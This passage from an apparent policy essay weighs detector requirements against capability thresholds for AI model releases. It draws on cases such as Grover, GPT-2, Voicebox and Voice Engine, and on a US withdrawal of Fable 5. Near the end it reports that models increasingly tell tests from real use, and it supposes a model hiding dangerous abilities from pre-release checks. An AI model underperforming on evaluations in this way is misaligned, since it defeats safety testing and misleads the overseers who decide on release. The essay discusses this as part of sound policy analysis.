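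It is doubtful that export law reaches this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for treating access to an AI model as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or its source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals from all countries, including allies.

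In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the steps the law requires before it controls an emerging technology, including consulting other agencies and notifying the public. Kessler told the July hearing that the department had not held an interagency review and that the kind of letter it had issued did not require one. His answer covers the department's letter, but it doesn't settle whether the department first had to identify the models as an emerging technology through the fuller process.

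A court could have tested these arguments. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority, but the case was still pending when the controls ended. A separate article in Just Security had predicted that judges would quickly stop any permit requirement without a plausible basis in law. The government instead wrote to one company and made a request to another. A court has little to review when a developer agrees to a request, and an 18-day restriction may end before a judge can rule.

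Neither main critic of the process opposes government power to stop a release. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also asked for a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts" on the night it lost both models. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of advanced models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

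## Whether proof requirements suit capability-gated decisions

The American review in 2026 was mainly about models' hacking ability, where a detector would have been no use. Malicious code does the same damage whether a person or a model wrote it, and a pathogen made with a chatbot's help is as infectious as any other. A detector can reduce only harms that depend on people being wrong about where something came from. Which proof makes sense therefore depends on what people fear from a particular release.

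### Three imagined releases

Suppose a company hosts a service that clones a voice from a short recording. The *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes a real voice-cloning model, warns of impersonation, voices synthesised without consent, and attempts to fool systems that identify speakers.

Impersonation works by deception, so a detector can help. Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 people a voice message that seems to come from a relative, and 200 of them check it with the company's detector. If the detector catches 80% of cloned messages, 160 people get a warning and 840 don't. If the harm is proportional to the number of people without a warning, it falls by 16%.

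A perfect detector would raise that figure from 16% to only 20%, while doubling the share of people who check would raise it to 32%. Before release, the developer can prove the detection rate but not how many people will use the tool. Even 16% may be too high, because people who check are probably more suspicious than average and harder to fool anyway, and someone who answers a live call has no file to upload. If a messaging company scanned everything, the harm could fall by 80%, but a 1% false positive rate would put false warnings on 10,000 of every million genuine messages.

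A bank that identifies customers by voice can scan every call, so a detector would be more useful there. It would do little for an actor whose voice a company copies without permission, because the actor loses work even if every listener knows the voice is synthetic. Checking that the speaker has agreed to the cloning deals with all of these harms before the voice is cloned. For this release, the most useful proof would be a test of that check, with a detector as a backup.

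If a general model could break into well-protected systems, a detector might expose some phishing emails, and a private log could help investigators trace an attack to an account. Neither would stop the model from finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. The relevant evidence is how well the model can hack and how long its safeguards hold against experts.

An open-weight image generator could pass every test of hacking and biology and still produce fake news photographs or sexual images of real people. A detector could help with the photographs, but anyone who downloads the model can turn off its watermark, and most determined deceivers probably would. If half of all deceivers did so and no other tool recognised their images, the 16% reduction would fall to 8%.

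Sexual images can humiliate someone even when viewers know they are fake, though a detector could help the victim prove that they are. A more relevant test would measure whether people can get the model to make such images, including after retraining it. The developer would have to run that test before publishing the weights.

### Detection in past release decisions

Developers have made several release decisions after testing a detector. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, to study how to defend against them. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), they found that the best detector of Grover's articles was a version of Grover itself. It was 92% accurate on a test set in which half the articles were machine-written, compared with 73% for the best alternative.

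This result was part of their argument for release, since keeping the generator private would also keep the best detector from defenders. According to The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, the team published the smaller versions and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Zellers also argued that Grover's articles weren't good enough to do serious damage, and that a serious adversary could build something bigger because training the largest version cost only $35,000.

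Detection influenced the decision about releasing Grover, but the detector did not have to reach a set accuracy first. Its 92% accuracy also depended on favourable conditions. It was trained on 5,000 examples of machine-written articles, and its accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the detector. With at most a few hundred examples, and none from a related model, it did about as well as chance. This supports requiring developers to help with detection, because they can supply examples before anyone misuses the model.

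OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2 that November, even though it considered its detector's rate of about 95% too low to rely on alone. GPAI later argued that the detection results implicitly supported publication, but OpenAI described detection as a difficulty in its announcement. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and knew that others could build similar models. It was also more inclined to publish because readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). The decision therefore depended partly on how much more capable the larger model was.

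Detection affected how OpenAI released the model more than whether it did. The company published a basic detector and sample output alongside a medium-sized version in May, and said it was publishing the full model's weights partly to help people detect text it generated. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found that detectors trained on small versions' output were less accurate on text from larger ones. A developer that releases a model in stages would therefore have to show at each stage that its detector still works. Solaiman and colleagues also agreed with the Grover team that publishing strong generators helps defenders, but warned that "releasing models enables misuse itself".

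In one of Solaiman and colleagues' partner studies, researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing. The detector Grover recognised only a small share of the model's output, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that if such a detector flags even 1% or 2% of a network's posts, moderators have good reason to suspect that the network uses a language model. A rule that required a high detection rate on single items would reject this detector, although it could help expose a propaganda campaign.

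Meta withheld its speech model Voicebox even though it had the best test result of all. *Voicebox* (2023) reports that a classifier told the model's output from original recordings with 100% accuracy. But the classifier was probably recognising traces of the vocoder, the software that turns a model's plan of a sound into audio. When the researchers also passed the real recordings through the vocoder, accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%, depending on how much of each clip Voicebox had generated. Based on the reported figures, the classifier wrongly flagged between 13% and 27% of the real recordings.

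Meta called the classifier "highly effective" in *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) but kept the model and code private because of the risk of misuse. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had also withheld a voice model, VALL-E. Knott and colleagues propose making a detector necessary for release but do not claim that it is sufficient, so Meta's decision is consistent with their proposal. But if a detector had been the only legal condition for release, and the regulator had accepted the easier of Meta's two tests, the law would have allowed a release that Meta thought too risky.

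Meta gave Audiobox, Voicebox's successor, a limited release later that year. *Audiobox* (2023) describes a watermark that survived a broad range of attacks, though the announcement gives no error rates. Anyone who wanted to add a voice to the public demo had to read out a prompt that changed every few moments, which made it hard to use a recording of someone else. Only selected researchers received the model itself, under a research licence. The watermark may have made Meta more willing to offer a demo, but the live prompt did more to prevent impersonation.

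OpenAI made a similar choice with Voice Engine, which clones a voice from a 15-second sample. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the company had planned to offer the tool to up to 100 developers but gave it to only about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators and others. Fortune (2024) noted that start-ups were already selling voice cloning and that officials in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that imitated President Biden.

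OpenAI watermarked Voice Engine's output and monitored how the model was used. But *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) says that any broad release should also require checks that the speaker has consented and that the voice isn't too similar to a prominent person's. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the same model had powered ChatGPT's preset voices since September 2023. OpenAI had thus released the harmless use widely but let only a few partners clone a particular person's voice. Neither post gives an accuracy figure for the watermark's detector.

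Holding the tool back also delayed its benefits. Doctors in the trial had used Voice Engine and a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. BGR reported that OpenAI still hadn't released the tool more than a year after announcing it. The company now lets eligible customers create custom voices, and its developer instructions require a separate recording in which the speaker consents.

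These decisions were voluntary, and a company may hold back a model to protect its reputation as well as the public, so they are weak evidence of how a legal requirement would work. Still, the developers mention no required detection rate in their accounts. For voice cloning, Meta and OpenAI relied more on limiting who could use the model and whose voices users could copy.

### A pass mark or a threshold

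A fixed pass mark either allows a model's release or blocks it. This suits a detector reasonably well, because a developer that fails can improve the watermark and try again without making the model less useful. A pass mark is harder to apply to dangerous abilities. A developer whose model fails a hacking test could pass by making the model worse at hacking, but the model would then also be worse at finding flaws for defenders to fix.

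A capability threshold instead triggers safeguards. Someone must still decide whether those safeguards are good enough, so this approach also needs a pass mark, which applies to the safeguards rather than the capability.

Suppose models must pass a safety test before release, and five of the 100 models that developers want to release are dangerous. The test misses a fifth of the dangerous models and wrongly stops a tenth of the safe ones. On average, it stops four dangerous models, lets one through, and delays 9.5 safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the test is worth having if the benefit of preventing one dangerous release outweighs the harm of delaying about 2.4 safe ones (9.5 ÷ 4).

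More generally, let b be the share of models that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous models the test stops, and f the share of safe models it wrongly stops. The break-even number of delays is

f(1 − b) / (d × b)

If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the same test delays about 12 safe models for every dangerous one it stops. Delaying 12 chatbots by a few weeks is a minor harm compared with a biological attack, but a major one compared with some spam. For catastrophic risks, testing can therefore be justified even when dangerous models are rare, as long as the test catches most of them.

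A detector requirement would do much worse at this job, because whether a tool can recognise a model's text has little to do with whether the model can hack. Suppose five of 100 models are dangerous, and a tenth of all models fail the detector requirement regardless of how dangerous they are. The requirement would then work no better than delaying models at random. On average, it would stop 0.5 dangerous models and delay 9.5 safe ones, or 19 safe models delayed for each dangerous release prevented.

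Thresholds reduce the number of delays by limiting the full test to models that might be dangerous. If a quick check picked out 20 of the original 100 models, including all five dangerous ones, the full test would on average still stop four dangerous models but delay only 1.5 safe ones.

The quick check can also make mistakes. If it missed one of the five dangerous models, the full test would, on average, stop 3.2 dangerous models and delay 1.6 safe ones. Testing all 100 models would stop 0.8 more dangerous models but delay 7.9 more safe ones. Testing every model would then be the better choice if one dangerous release were worse than about ten delays.

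### How the form of release changes the sum

These figures assume that a dangerous release does all its harm and that a delay gives nobody any benefit, but neither is always true. The table applies the full test to all 100 models and changes one assumption at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Form of release | Assumption | Dangerous releases' worth of harm prevented | Cost in full delays | Delays that one dangerous release must outweigh |
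|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nobody can recall the model | 4 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| Hosted service | Withdrawing a dangerous model would prevent half its harm anyway | 2 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Partners first, public later | Partners do no harm, and their access halves the cost of a delay | 4 | 4.75 | 1.2 |

Being able to recall a model weakens the case for a strict test before release, because the developer can still limit the harm afterward. How much it weakens the case depends on how quickly someone notices the danger. Fable 5 had already been public for three days when the US government made Anthropic withdraw it.

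Staged release makes a test's mistakes less harmful. Partners can still use a safe model that the test wrongly stopped, and they may notice a danger that the test missed. They need enough time, though. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Two weeks with partners may be enough to patch some software, but it won't reveal much about how the public will use a model.

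The case for a pass mark is stronger for open-weight models, because withholding the weights is the only dependable safeguard once a model reaches a dangerous threshold. A developer can't recall published weights, so wrongly releasing a dangerous model is harder to correct than wrongly delaying a safe one. Delays may also do more harm with open models, since many researchers and small companies depend on them, and the table doesn't include that harm.

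### The reply from supporters of universal proof

Supporters of universal proof can answer that a threshold doesn't remove the need to test every model, because nobody knows whether a model crosses the threshold until someone tests it. A developer that tests less thoroughly will also find fewer dangerous models.

The evidence supports them on this point. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The quick check would then miss a dangerous model, and if that model could help kill thousands of people, catching it would be well worth ten delays.

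But a model that hides its ability from the quick check may also hide it from the full test, and universal testing would then catch fewer dangerous models than the calculation suggests. Universal testing helps most when the quick check fails for ordinary reasons, such as too little time or a careless developer. It would also spread the few expert testers across many more models. A cheap check that every developer must run, with outsiders repeating some of the checks, would answer much of the objection without fully reviewing every small model.

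Supporters can also argue that many small models can together produce more deceptive content than a leading one. If one leading image generator produced ten million deceptive pictures a year and 500 small ones produced 40,000 each, the small generators would produce 20 million in total, though none would reach a threshold designed for catastrophes. The realism threshold that Knott and colleagues proposed would cover such models.

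This is a strong argument for a detector requirement that covers small models, since the harm from deception grows with the number of fakes. The argument is weaker for biology and hacking, where 500 models that can't help an attacker are usually no more useful than one, but an attacker might combine several specialised models or retrain a small one for a single task.

The main difficulty with applying the detector requirement so widely is enforcing it. If many of the minor generators had open weights, users could turn the watermark off, so few of the 20 million pictures might be marked even if a regulator required proof from all 500 developers.
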